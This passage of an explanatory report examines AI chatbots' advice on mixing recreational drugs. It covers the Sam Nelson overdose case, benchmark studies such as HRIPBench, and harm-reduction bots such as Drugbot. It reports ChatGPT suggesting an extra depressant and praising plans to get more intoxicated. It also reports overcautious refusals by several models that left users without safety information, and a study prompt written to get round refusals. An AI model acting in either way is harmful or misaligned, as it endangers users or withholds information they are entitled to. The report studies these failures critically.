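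Peers make dangerous mistakes too, and some also recommend benzodiazepines for bad trips. SFGATE notes that ChatGPT's cough syrup advice used a term common on Reddit, and that OpenAI reportedly trained its models on years of Reddit threads. On a forum, other users can object to bad advice and a moderator can remove it, but Nelson got something like forum advice in a private conversation, where nobody could do either.

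### Should ChatGPT have refused throughout?

The argument for refusing is that if ChatGPT had kept giving its 2023 answer, Nelson would not have received a plan for cough syrup or a suggested amount of Xanax. Rob Eleveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told SFGATE there was "zero chance" that general-purpose models could be safe on such questions, because their training data includes so much false information. He wants health products to use only vetted information and to require licences.

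But the 2023 refusal didn't protect Nelson either. He had said he was trying not to overdose, and he left without learning the signs of an overdose or which mixtures to avoid. He might have gone to a forum, or guessed. Refusing all such questions would also have turned away the friend who asked about an overdose on 17 May, who got ChatGPT's best answer. Smolin's approach is better than refusing or complying. A chatbot can decline to suggest an amount and still explain the danger, ask what else the person has taken and tell them to get help.

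"Harm reduction done badly" is a fairly good description of what ChatGPT did in the last conversation. It gave a warning and a condition, apparently to limit the risk, and then undid both by suggesting more of the wrong kind of drug. The description is too generous for the cough syrup conversation, where ChatGPT helped Nelson get more intoxicated and praised him for planning to take more. One of the National Harm Reduction Coalition's principles is not to minimise real danger, so it is wrong to call that plan harm reduction.

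A third explanation is that nobody was responsible for what happened to Nelson. This can mean that nobody was watching or that nobody was legally answerable, and the two problems need different remedies. The man in the pub got help because two volunteers were paying attention to him. A court judgment wouldn't have put anyone in Nelson's conversation with ChatGPT, but it could give OpenAI a strong reason to design a way for someone to step in.

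Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care for chatbot companies. Such a duty would answer Turner-Scott's question to Congress, but a company worried about lawsuits might refuse every drug question or have staff read private conversations. People who avoid doctors for fear of exposure might then avoid chatbots too. The effect would depend largely on whether the law also treated an unhelpful refusal in an emergency as a failure.

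This seems to have gone on for 18 months because no one was responsible for watching the chats. Any experienced volunteer who saw a week of them would have been alarmed. The lack of oversight doesn't explain the last reply, which was bad advice whether or not anyone was watching. Fixing that reply would probably have been easier than providing oversight, and it might have been enough that night.

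### What one death can show

One well-documented case shows that a widely used chatbot could give this advice repeatedly, despite OpenAI's policies against tailored medical advice, but not how often this happens. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when SFGATE published its investigation, and the news doesn't cover people who read a good warning and decide not to mix drugs. The extracts are also selective, since a reporter chose them from 18 months of logs and the lawyers had every reason to choose the worst.

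The case can't prove that ChatGPT caused the death either. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* reports the parents' claim that Nelson would still be alive if not for ChatGPT's flawed programming. That may be true, but he already used all three drugs and might have mixed them anyway. However, he seems to have taken kratom with Xanax two weeks earlier, and ChatGPT told him that what he felt was normal, missing a chance to warn him before he took them together again.

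In a case with some similarities, Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, died in 2026 after tapering off her anti-seizure medicine with ChatGPT's help. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025 and that ChatGPT reassured her about warning signs. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it had removed the model involved from the app, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *'डॉक्टर को भूल जाओ, मैं सही सलाह दूंगा'* (2026).

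Wan was stopping a medicine, not mixing drugs, so her case isn't evidence about combinations. It does make it more plausible that very heavy use and reassuring replies are dangerous together. But both cases became public because grieving families searched chat logs, and we can't estimate a rate from two such cases. OpenAI could estimate one by sampling conversations in which someone says they have taken a depressant, then counting how often ChatGPT suggests another depressant and how often it tells them to get help.

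## Chatbots tested against peer sources, and one built by a charity

Outsiders can test chatbots' advice about mixing drugs by asking their own questions and comparing the answers with a source they trust, but they can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations to find out how often it gives dangerous advice. Researchers were running such tests before Sam Nelson's death became public, and the results matter to many people. Euronews' *One in three young adults use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a US survey in which a third of young adults went to chatbots for information about drugs or alcohol. According to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), a commentary from a health-law centre at Harvard, poison centres and emergency departments report seeing patients who acted on a chatbot's advice about drug interactions.

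### What clinicians made of the early answers

In *Evaluating generative AI responses to real-world drug-related questions*, Giorgi, Isman and colleagues (2024) took 75 questions from three Reddit recovery forums, with equal numbers about alcohol, cannabis and opioids. They put the questions to ChatGPT-4 and a small version of Meta's LLaMA-2, then removed any wording that showed the replies were machine-written. Seven clinicians rated the replies as if a colleague had written them for a patient.

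The clinicians rated the replies highly. A substance-use counsellor then checked the facts and found that some replies ignored suicidal thoughts, gave the wrong emergency helpline or endorsed detoxing at home.

The researchers hadn't asked the clinicians to check facts, so the study doesn't show that the chatbots' answers misled them. The study also gives no error rate, because the counsellor's check wasn't systematic. The prompt may have caused some of the errors. In it, the researchers told the models that the questions were for research and that nobody was really at risk, so that the models wouldn't refuse to answer. This makes the study a poor test of how a model responds to someone who is suicidal.

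Giorgi and colleagues also asked whether someone could safely stop heavy, long-term heroin use at home, and had GPT-4 reword the background to that question 100 times. The model's yes-or-no answer varied between versions. The researchers seem to have used a setting that makes replies more random than usual, so the wording may not explain all of the variation. Still, Nelson got a different answer about Xanax by changing one word.

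*Lived Experience Not Found* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 239 Reddit posts about psychiatric medicines and compared their answers with those of experts. The models first had to identify whether a post described a bad reaction to a medicine. Without worked examples, Claude 3 Opus was the most accurate, at 77%, but it also flagged a reaction in 42% of the posts where the experts found none. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 97% of them.

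The models then had to advise the person. The best model's advice was about 71% aligned with a doctor's, and on average the models gave less advice that the person could act on. Chandra and colleagues point out that false alarms could lead patients to stop their treatment. For example, a "higher risk" label might lead someone to stop taking an antidepressant. But the experts' judgments were an imperfect standard, because all three initially agreed on only 48% of the posts.

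These models are long out of date, and neither study was about recreational combinations.

### HRIPBench and its 150 questions about mixing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, so that anyone can put the same test to several models. Kaixuan Wang, who led the interviews with Reddit moderators described earlier, also led the first benchmark on harm-reduction information. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *HRIPBench*, put together 2,160 questions of three types:

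| Type of question | Number | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this safe? (yes or no) | 1,638 | Drug-information websites |
| How much, how long, how pure? | 372 | Drug-information websites |
| Is it safe to mix these two drugs? | 150 | TripSit's label and note for the pair |

The websites included DrugScience, a scientific charity, and Talk to Frank, the British government's drug-information service. For the first two types, the model GPT-4o-mini extracted questions and answers from the text. A simple script generated the questions about mixing by putting each pair of drugs into the same sentence.

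The researchers tested 11 models, including four from OpenAI and two built for medicine, and asked each one every question twice. In the first round, the models could use only what they had learned in training. For the questions about mixing drugs, the prompt also gave TripSit's definitions and told the model to choose one label and explain it in a sentence. "Unknown" wasn't among the choices, so a model with no good basis for an answer had to guess.

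In the second round, the researchers used retrieval, which means giving a model passages from chosen documents to answer from. It worked like this:

1. They split the harm-reduction sources into short, slightly overlapping passages.
2. For each question, the software ran two searches. One looked for passages with a similar meaning and the other for exact words, such as a drug's name.
3. It combined the two rankings by giving each passage *d* a score.
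4. It added the three highest-scoring passages to the prompt.

The score in step 3 was

score(*d*) = Σ 1 / (*k* + rank of *d* in each search)

where *k* is a constant that stops one high rank from deciding everything. With *k* set to 60, a common choice, a passage that comes fifth in both searches scores 2/65, or about 0.031. One that comes first in one search and doesn't appear in the other scores only 1/61, or about 0.016.

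### How the models did on combinations

Most of the models got some of TripSit's labels right, and when they were wrong they tended to overrate the risk. Exaggerated warnings can do harm by making people lose trust in a chatbot, just as they can with a chart.

The models also underrated some risks, a few of them badly. TripSit labels opioids with ketamine "Dangerous" because someone who passes out may choke on vomit. OpenAI's o4-mini answered that the two drugs, "under careful medical supervision, present low risk." That is arguably true in an operating theatre, where an anaesthetist watches the patient's airway, but it is useless to somebody at home, and nothing in the question suggested a hospital. Models made the same mistake on the yes-or-no questions, where a phrase such as "under medical supervision" turned a correct "no" into a "yes".

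With retrieval, the severe underestimates disappeared but milder ones became more common. Some models also gave usable answers less often. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had both answered all 150 questions about mixing without retrieval, but with it they answered 93.3% and 91.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to models rewording the labels or reasoning in circles.

OpenBioLLM, one of the medical models, fell from 82.7% to zero because it put a placeholder in its replies where a source should have been. Its advice was the closest to the doctor's in Chandra and colleagues' study, so a good result on one test of drug advice may be a poor predictor of results on another.

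### What counts as a severe underestimate

Wang and colleagues count an answer as an underestimate if it is one level safer than TripSit's label, and as severe if it is two or more levels safer. But the examples in their paper don't fit the scale they gave the models, which has "Unsafe" between "Caution" and "Dangerous":

| TripSit's label | Model's answer | Levels apart on TripSit's scale | Levels apart in the paper's examples |
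|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Unsafe | 1 | No example |
| Dangerous | Caution | 2 | 1 |
| Dangerous | Low Risk | 3 | 2 |

If the scoring followed the examples, a program that answered "Caution" to everything would never make a severe underestimate. On TripSit's 27 labels for MDMA, it would get 10 right, overrate the risk of 11 and underrate the risk of 6. All six underestimates would count as mild, even though TripSit labels five of those pairs "Dangerous".

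So the result that looks best for retrieval may partly reflect models moving from "Low Risk" to "Caution" on pairs that can kill. TripSit defines "Caution" as not usually physically harmful, so someone who hears that about opioids and ketamine is hardly better off than someone told "Low Risk".

Alternatively, the examples may be loosely worded and the scoring may have used all four levels. The result would then be stronger than it looks, because calling a "Dangerous" pair "Caution" would count as a severe error, and retrieval would have eliminated such errors. A table of how often the models gave each answer for each TripSit label would settle the question.

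### Marking a model against a volunteer chart

When a model and TripSit disagree, the model isn't always wrong. TripSit's labels come from volunteers, and many older labels have no explanation or source.

For example, TripSit's chart gives tramadol with alcohol and tramadol with nitrous oxide the same warning but different labels. A model that called both pairs "Dangerous" would match only one of the chart's labels, although its answers would be more consistent than the chart's.

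Sometimes two sources disagree and neither is wrong, because they are rating different things. For example, TripSit calls MDMA with SSRI antidepressants low risk, while Australia's Alcohol and Drug Foundation calls the pair "higher risk". A model that has learned from health agencies' websites will probably answer more like the foundation, and would lose marks for overrating the risk if its answer were scored against TripSit's.

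Some of the overrating in HRIPBench may therefore be a disagreement between TripSit and the health agencies that the models picked up in training. Finding out how much would mean checking each mismatch, which wouldn't be a big job with only 150 pairs. Pharmacologists and experienced peers could judge each disputed pair without knowing which answer came from the chart.

This doesn't excuse the answer about opioids and ketamine. When a model rates a combination "Low Risk" and a chart lists it as "Dangerous", it makes sense to assume the model is wrong until someone has checked, because underestimating a danger does much more harm than overestimating it.

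Even a perfect score wouldn't show how a chatbot handles most of what makes real questions hard. Every test question about mixing drugs named only two, with no antidepressant, third drink or earlier conversation. Nelson's last question involved at least three drugs, one of which he didn't mention, and came after 18 months of chats.

### Retrieval as an open-book exam

TripSit's chart was also among the documents that the software could retrieve, so in the second round a model could look up the label that the researchers would mark its answer against. This is a useful test of whether the software can find and copy a label, but it is weak evidence that retrieval makes a model's judgement safer.

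Surprisingly, the models still got answers wrong. Perhaps the three passages sometimes described each drug separately and left out the row for the pair, or a passage ended between a pair and its label. A few lines of code that looked up both names in TripSit's database would have scored 100%. A language model is more useful for working out which drugs a misspelled, slang-filled message refers to, so that code can look them up.

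The yes-or-no questions are a better test of what retrieval changes, because there are far more of them. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 88.0% to 93.0%, and the published rates allow a rough reconstruction of its errors:

| GPT-4.1's errors on 1,638 questions | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "no" when the source said "yes" | About 174 | About 92 |
| Answered "yes" when the source said "no" | About 23 | About 23 |

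A "yes" usually meant that something was safe. Retrieval therefore made GPT-4.1 much less likely to warn people against things that its sources considered safe, but it didn't reduce the more dangerous errors. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern. For o3-mini, the dangerous errors fell slightly, from about 37 to 32.

OpenBioLLM shows that caution alone is of little use. It answered "no" to nearly every question and scored 59% without retrieval, compared with about 52% for a program that always answered "no".

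The models were much worse with numbers. On questions about amounts and timing, accuracy was often below 60%, even when the researchers accepted answers that were off by half. Retrieval helped, but not enough. In one case, o3-mini recommended more ketamine than the source's starting figure for a very strong effect. These errors are a good reason to keep chatbots from discussing amounts at all, even if they are allowed to say which drugs are dangerous together.

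### Has anyone tested newer models?

No published study from 2026 seems to have tested current models on recreational drug combinations. All the models in HRIPBench date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them. Newer models are generally much more capable, so HRIPBench's scores probably understate what current models know about pharmacology. It is less clear that they would ask what else someone has taken, or maintain a warning for ten hours.

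Several recent studies come close to the subject without covering it:

| Study | What the researchers tested | Why it doesn't answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support* | Seven chatbots, with a fictional person asking for help over seven days | Only about alcohol misuse |
| Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* | Harm ratings for 28 drugs, from ChatGPT and 110 medical students | Rates drugs singly, not in pairs |
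| Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* | Four models' advice on filters for injecting | Not about mixing, and the answers date from July 2025 |

Researchers at Northeastern University also tested eight chatbots on 16 mental health conditions and found that safeguards were much weaker for substance use than for suicide and self-harm (Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*).

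Choo and colleagues' study is the most useful of these because it shows how much the choice of chatbot mattered. The researchers turned the advice of established harm-reduction services into a 60-point marking scheme. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and ChatGPT-4o scored 77%, while a version of DeepSeek R1 scored 22% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 18%. The last two refused to explain how to use a filter, which protects people who inject drugs against infection. DeepSeek's answer also described filters as "unreliable and unsafe", and a person who believed that might inject without one.

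That version of DeepSeek appears to be the same model that answered nearly every question in HRIPBench. The two studies asked different questions and also set the model up differently. Wang and colleagues gave it a role and a required format, whereas Choo and colleagues typed in their questions as a member of the public would. A model can therefore answer more often in a benchmark than it does when the public uses it.

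Choo and colleagues didn't ask follow-up questions, so their study can't show whether good answers get worse as a conversation goes on. A review from April 2026, *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, still relies on Giorgi and colleagues and another early study for its evidence on errors about drugs. By the time researchers publish a test, the public has usually moved on to another model. It would help if researchers released their questions and marking scheme in a form that anyone could rerun as soon as a new model comes out.

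### Drugbot, a chatbot with a short reading list

The British charity Cranstoun, which runs drug and alcohol services, offers a chatbot called Drugbot that relies on information retrieved from chosen sources. It is free and anonymous, covers the UK and is for people aged 18 or over. The technology company Substancy developed it.

Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* reports that Substancy first worked on Drugbot with harm-reduction professionals in summer 2023, when only professionals could use it. An early public version that accepted anonymous feedback followed in December. A moderator pinned it in r/Drugs, which drew comments from people who use drugs. By this account, the public began using Drugbot after professionals had set its tone. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs told Filter that people who use drugs should be involved at every stage, starting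 with planning.

TalkingDrugs' *Is There a Place for AI in Harm Reduction?* lists the sources Drugbot used around the time Cranstoun launched it. They included Crew, DrugScience and two sites written by volunteers, Wikipedia and PsychonautWiki, but not TripSit. Substancy's founder, Ivan Ezquerra-Romano, described the software as a "decision tree of AI models". One model classifies each question and passes it to another that specialises in that type, and the second model answers from the sources. Drugbot also links to the original pages so people can check its answers.

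Ezquerra-Romano and his colleague Mark Tudor argue for this design in *Curated, Not Scraped*, an article for DrugScience. They say ordinary chatbots learn from a mixture of good guidance, old guidance, myths and jokes, and present it all in the same calm voice. They want experts to check and date every source before a chatbot can use it. They also object to companies taking forum posts without consent, since someone who asks other members for help hasn't agreed to let a company use the post to train a commercial product.

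They have their own product to promote, but the argument is mostly sound. HRIPBench partly supports it, because most models were more accurate when given chosen sources. But choosing sources also means choosing a side where they disagree. The Alcohol and Drug Foundation's chatbot, dib, answers only from the foundation's website. If dib and a chatbot that uses TripSit's chart both report their sources accurately, they will disagree about combining MDMA with an SSRI.

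### What Drugbot refuses, and when it points to a person

Drugbot avoids questions about buying or making drugs, and it doesn't independently advise on medical detox or recommend medicines, according to Filter. At its launch, Cranstoun and Substancy explained in Drink and Drugs News' *Time for a chat* that it covers the risks of mixing drugs and the signs of an overdose. Within these limits, it can still answer the kind of question that ChatGPT refused to answer for Nelson in 2023.

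The developers designed Drugbot to suggest human help when a message points to a risk of overdose, a wound or a first injection. A reporter for TalkingDrugs tested it with questions about injecting, tapering off heroin and mental health, and each time it gave some initial advice and recommended organisations to contact. When the reporter described an emergency, such as struggling to breathe, it suggested the emergency services. This was one person's trial of an early version, but the replies were sensible. The reply about heroin suggests that general advice is harder to separate from detox guidance than the rule implies.

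*Screen time*, the team's account of its progress in Drink and Drugs News about ten months after the launch, opens with a woman at a concert who has taken cocaine and asks whether adding MDMA would be dangerous. Drugbot replies that the safest option is not to take the pill, then suggests ways to lower the risk if she does. The reply follows the same order as Northern Ireland's leaflet and is much better than what ChatGPT told Nelson.

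But in the team's story, Drugbot doesn't ask her anything. She is alone, already intoxicated and separated from her friend, and she might also have been drinking or be taking an antidepressant. The Loop's staff would have asked about both before advising her. The story reads like an illustration rather than a transcript, so real conversations may go differently, but the team chose it to show what Drugbot does well.

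### How the team finds and fixes errors

Drugbot once treated swallowing steroids as less harmful than injecting them, as is often true of other drugs. It didn't account for the liver damage that steroids can cause when swallowed. The team set Drugbot to refuse every question about steroids until they had added more information and tested it.

This was the right response, and the error shows a limit of curated sources. They expose a model to less nonsense, but the model may fill in what they don't cover with a general rule. Such gaps are common for combinations, because even a large library won't cover most groups of three drugs. For example, a rule that two stimulants are usually less dangerous than two depressants would fail for someone asking about a stimulant that interacts with their medicine.

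Users can leave feedback, and their requests led to a tool that finds local services. By the time the team wrote the article, people had used it 735 times since August. That shows some interest in seeing a person, though people who open a list of services may not go to one.

The team was also building alerts based on results from WEDINOS, the Welsh service that tests posted samples. Someone who asked about a drug would be told if a sample sold under that name in a nearby town had turned out to be something else. This could be the most valuable addition for advice on mixing, because correct advice about a drug doesn't protect someone who has unknowingly bought a different one.

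There is little evidence of how well Drugbot works. Cranstoun reports "high levels of accuracy" on more than 20,000 questions in the pilot, which experts checked, but gives no error rate. A panel of harm-reduction experts now scores a selection of anonymous conversations. The team says mistakes are "few and far between", without giving the scores. No independent group seems to have published an evaluation.

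The team admits that it can't read all of the roughly 100 messages Drugbot receives daily. If one reply in a hundred were seriously wrong, Drugbot would give about one bad answer a day. Reviewers who read one message in 20 would see a bad answer only about every three weeks, so mistakes would seem rare to them. Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano write that a chatbot deserves trust only if outsiders can examine and challenge the sources it uses. Publishing the panel's scores, particularly for questions about mixing drugs, would be a good way to meet that standard.

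The organisations that run other harm-reduction chatbots mostly report how many people use them. Cranstoun says Drugbot helped more than 6,000 people in its first year, and dib had more than 45,000 conversations in its first year (Alcohol and Drug Foundation's *Award nominations for drug information chatbot* (2026)). About 30,000 people used Toxibot, which the Argentinian Association of Harm Reduction runs on WhatsApp. Toxibot can also show users reagent results for pills that other people have had tested. The association warns that the AI part is experimental and says it doesn't control the replies. All of these figures measure only reach, the lowest step of the evidence ladder.

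### A prototype for Reddit's moderators

After HRIPBench, Kaixuan Wang built a prototype chatbot for the communities whose moderators had described their problems in the interviews. Wang's doctoral thesis at the University of St Andrews, *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities* (2026), describes the process. It began with a workshop for harm-reduction practitioners, researchers and one moderator, followed by the interviews, and Wang based the prototype on both. Wang then tested the prototype with benchmarks and asked experts to review it.

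Expert moderators said that the prototype gave more effective support than Reddit's existing automated tools. They are well placed to judge, because they see those tools' mistakes every day. But the tools are easy to improve on, since AutoModerator often fails to account for context. A more important comparison is with an experienced member who replies an hour later, or with no reply, which some people get when they post at four in the morning.

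Wang also reports that the prototype helped to reduce severe health risks, but this is the moderators' opinion of its answers, not a count of people who suffered less harm. The evaluation also found risks, and Wang concludes that such a system needs clear limits and structured human oversight. Wang proposes next working out how people and AI should share the job, starting from the views of people who use drugs.

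## Which practices an AI assistant can take over, and which need a person

Wang's proposal to work out how people and AI should share the job makes sense, because peer services do many different tasks and an assistant may be much better at some than at others. For example, looking up the label for a pair of drugs in a database is very different from noticing over the phone that someone's breathing has changed.

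| Practice | Information it needs | Can an assistant have it? | Worst likely mistake | Evidence on software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a risk label | The drugs' names and a current database | Yes | Calling a deadly pair low risk | HRIPBench, on 150 pairs |
| Giving a reason | The mechanism, or a note by someone who knows it | Often | Inventing one | Very little |
| Citing sources | The documents | Yes | Citing a page that doesn't support the claim | Very little |
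| Publishing dated corrections | Reports of errors | Yes, if people send them | Repeating an old error | Drugbot's pause on steroids |
| Saying "unknown" | Where the evidence stops | Partly | A guess that looks like knowledge | HRIPBench left "Unknown" out |
| Asking what else someone has taken | The person's own account | Yes, if they give it | Missing a third drug | Chat logs |
| Naming danger signs | A short, fixed list | Yes | An ambulance called too late | A reporter's trial of Drugbot |
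| Declining to strengthen an effect | What a further drug would do | Mostly | Suggesting a second depressant | Sam Nelson's chat logs |
| Judging impairment | Breathing, colour, speech, responses | Only some of it | Missing an overdose | Apparently none |
| Staying until danger passes | A location and someone to send | Only if arranged beforehand | A silence that nobody notices | Only for lines staffed by people |
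| Knowing the local supply | Recent tests and local reports | Partly | Reassurance about a bad batch | Apparently none |
| Answering for a mistake | Who came to harm, and how | Rarely | Nobody learns of the harm | Undecided lawsuits |

### Labels, reasons, sources and corrections

An assistant can give a label reliably if ordinary code looks it up and the language model only works out which drugs the person means. The remaining risk is in the names. Suppose the model recognises 98% of drug names correctly, whatever the slang or spelling. The chance that it gets every name right is then

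0.98² ≈ 96% for two drugs, and 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% for four.

The 98% figure is invented, but a correct label for the wrong drug looks the same as a correct answer. The assistant should therefore repeat the drug names in plain words so that the person can point out a mistake.

Explaining why a combination has a particular label is harder to hand over to an assistant. A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any label, including a wrong one, and 12 of TripSit's 27 labels for combinations with MDMA have neither a note nor a source. If an assistant wrote the missing explanations itself, it would make a volunteer's unexplained judgement look like research. It should use a note that a person wrote, or say that the chart includes no explanation.

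Software can do the tedious part of checking sources. A program can check that a linked page exists and names both drugs, and send the failures to a person. This check would probably have flagged the papers TripSit cites for MDMA with lithium. Someone who can read a pharmacology paper still has to judge whether a page supports the claim it is cited for.

An assistant's clearest advantage over a poster is that it can be corrected for everybody at once, as Drugbot's team could do by stopping its answers about steroids. But a general chatbot's answers can also change whenever the company updates the model, and no company seems to publish a list of the drug pairs whose answers changed. Making one wouldn't be hard. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, so a company could ask the old and new models about every pair, have a pharmacologist review the answers that changed, and publish them with a date, as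 Liverpool's team does. Someone who got a wrong answer last month would still not know, unless the service had user accounts and wrote to them.

### Admitting ignorance and asking questions

When a database has no entry for a pair of drugs, code can report that nobody has rated it and add D'Agostino's warning that missing evidence never means low risk. A model answering from its training has no missing entry to detect, so it has to estimate whether its answer would be reliable. There are hardly any figures on how well models do this with drug combinations. Researchers could test it easily by asking models about drugs that don't exist, since any risk rating would be wrong.

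Software is well suited to asking what else someone has taken, because it can ask the same questions consistently at any hour. General chatbots often don't ask. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately but lack medical nuance*, describes an evaluation in which chatbots' answers about addiction mostly agreed with national guidelines but often lacked the details that an individual decision needs. The questions weren't about combining drugs, where missing details probably matter more because a third drug can change the whole answer.

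The assistant also has to remember what it learns. According to the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know this. The assistant could therefore lose track of a drink that somebody mentioned early in the evening. It would be safer to keep a separate on-screen list of everything the person has taken, which a friend or a paramedic could also read.

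People may admit things to software that they would hide from a doctor, but nobody seems to have compared what they tell software with what they tell a volunteer.

### Danger signs, and declining to strengthen an effect

Clinicians can approve a list of danger signs in advance, so an AI assistant doesn't have to write one. Someone who is heavily sedated can't check their own breathing, so the assistant should offer the list early, in a form the person can send to a flatmate or friend.

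A rule against helping people strengthen a drug's effect is hard to apply because people seldom ask for that directly. Nelson, for example, asked about nausea. A stricter rule, that the assistant never proposes another recreational drug or sedative for any reason, would work better. A second model could check each draft reply against this rule without seeing the rest of the conversation, so hours of friendly chat couldn't affect the result. The check would occasionally block a harmless reply, but that seems acceptable.

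OpenAI already tells its models not to let their own earlier messages affect how they interpret its higher rules. That instruction is right, but the model that has to follow it may be the one drifting. A good test would adapt the method of Uscher-Pines and colleagues, who gave chatbots 25 prompts based on Reddit posts over a simulated week and had four clinicians rate the transcripts. Using questions about combining drugs would show whether a chatbot that gives a warning on Monday still gives it on Sunday.

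### Can software tell that someone is slipping into an overdose?

An assistant in a text chat can measure some things more precisely than a volunteer can, such as how much slower and more misspelled someone's messages have become. With a camera it could see more. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, an assistant watching a kitchen by video should say nothing about an unattended pan but speak up when the pan starts to smoke. That is sensible in a kitchen, but with depressants an equally clear sign may be blue lips, which is much too late for a first warning.

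Speaking up sooner means more false alarms. Suppose one in 200 late-night conversations involves somebody who is slipping into an overdose, and software catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations:

- true alarms: 50 × 0.90 = 45
- false alarms: 9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498

Only about one alarm in 12 would be real. If every alarm sent an ambulance, perhaps with police, people would soon stop using the service or giving their location. If an alarm only made the assistant ask the person to answer, wake somebody or accept a call from a volunteer, the 498 false alarms would do little harm. These numbers are invented too, but real overdoses will be a small minority of conversations in any general service, so most alarms would still be false with better software. The assistant can notice that something may be wrong, and a person should decide what to do about it.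 The exception is when someone stops responding after describing a dangerous mixture, because waiting for a volunteer could be fatal.

### Staying, knowing the local supply and answering for mistakes

Software can stay with someone without getting tired or going off shift, but most chatbots reply only when the person writes, and the most worrying thing a person can do is stop writing. With a timer, an assistant could check in every few minutes and, if it got no answer, alert a contact the person had chosen. Canada's overdose line works because callers first agree on a plan and give their location. An assistant would need both, as well as someone who can go to the person's door.

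General chatbots aren't set up to monitor a user and call for help. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user reports a stranger outside the house, and OpenAI treats a reply that the assistant is contacting the police as "overstepping". That is a reasonable default for a chatbot that can't check the user's address and doesn't have consent to call. Somebody who signed up for monitoring would have given an address and consent, so a specialised service could have a different rule.

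An AI assistant can do part of the work of tracking the local drug supply. A model's training ends months before anyone uses it, but with a live feed of test results, like the one Drugbot's team was building, an assistant could tell users about last week's tablets. The feed would cover only what people submit for testing, and an outreach worker may hear that two regulars collapsed after using the same batch before any laboratory has a sample. Software could collect such reports from users, but someone would have to judge which to believe, since a seller could send false ones about a rival. The assistant would also need to warn users that "no alerts in your area", like "unknown", does not mean safe.

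Courts may eventually make AI companies more answerable for bad advice than most volunteers are. A stranger who gives lethal advice on a forum can delete the account, and TripSit tells visitors that its volunteers aren't trained professionals. A company is easier to find and sue. Besides the Nelson and Wan families' cases, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

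In a good peer service, a volunteer who gave bad advice may see the user return the next day, or hear from a colleague that the user ended up in hospital, and will remember it. An AI assistant receives no such feedback unless someone arranges it. A named member of staff who receives every report of harm, and can switch off a type of answer the same day, would supply much of what is missing.

### One question put to five services

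Suppose someone who has been drinking can't sleep late one evening and asks whether they can take a diazepam tablet. They don't mention that they took codeine for backache that afternoon, that the tablet came from a friend of a friend, or that they are alone. Alcohol, codeine and diazepam are all depressants, so the person shouldn't take the tablet and shouldn't be alone.

The person will find alcohol and benzodiazepines under "Dangerous" on a combination chart within seconds, and the label won't change if they disagree with it. But they will learn about the codeine only if they think to look it up and know that it is an opioid, and they can rely on the label only if the tablet really is diazepam.

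On a forum, somebody may well ask where the tablet came from, because members know about fakes. Several people saying "don't" could be more persuasive than one label, but somebody else may reply that they do it all the time. On r/Drugs, the question might get only an automatic link because the answer is easy to look up, and a useful reply could arrive after the person has stopped waiting.

A live volunteer who follows TripSit's guide will ask about every drug, and so has a good chance of hearing about the codeine. The volunteer can notice slow or muddled replies, learn that the person is alone, and stay with them. But the volunteer can't see the person or test the tablet, and might mistake sedation for ordinary tiredness, especially while reassuring three other people.

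**A general chatbot** would probably give a good first warning. It might even have a record of the codeine, which none of the other services would have, if the person had asked it about backache that afternoon. The danger comes after the warning, when the person may answer that they have only had a few and have done this before, or ask what else would help them sleep. A list of alternatives meant to help could include another sedative. If the person then stops replying, the chatbot takes no action.

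**A purpose-built bot** such as Drugbot can draw on checked text, refuse to recommend a medicine and offer a phone number. It could also have an alert about fake diazepam. It will miss the codeine unless its designers programmed it to ask what other drugs the person has taken, and it too can't follow up until the person writes again. The person also has to know the bot exists, and at that hour most people will open whatever is already on their phone.

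Suppose the person adds that they have already swallowed the tablet. The chart's label stays the same, and the forum is too slow. Either bot should stop discussing the combination, tell them to wake or ring someone who can come over, name the danger signs, give them a way to reach a live helper, and urge them to call an ambulance if they are getting drowsy. Since this changes the answer more than anything else, an assistant should ask at the start whether the person has already taken the drug and whether anyone is with them, which requires no pharmacology.

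### What OpenAI's rules say about drugs

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A new part of the Spec covers how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what someone wants.

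The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he finds the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same ranking of instructions. He also notes many small edits, so the exact words of the 2025 rules may have changed. Four of those rules bear on mixing drugs:

- **Information hazards.** The model may give neutral facts about something dangerous, but no detailed steps or calculations that would increase the risk. OpenAI's example is methamphetamine: an overview and its dangers are fine, a recipe never is.
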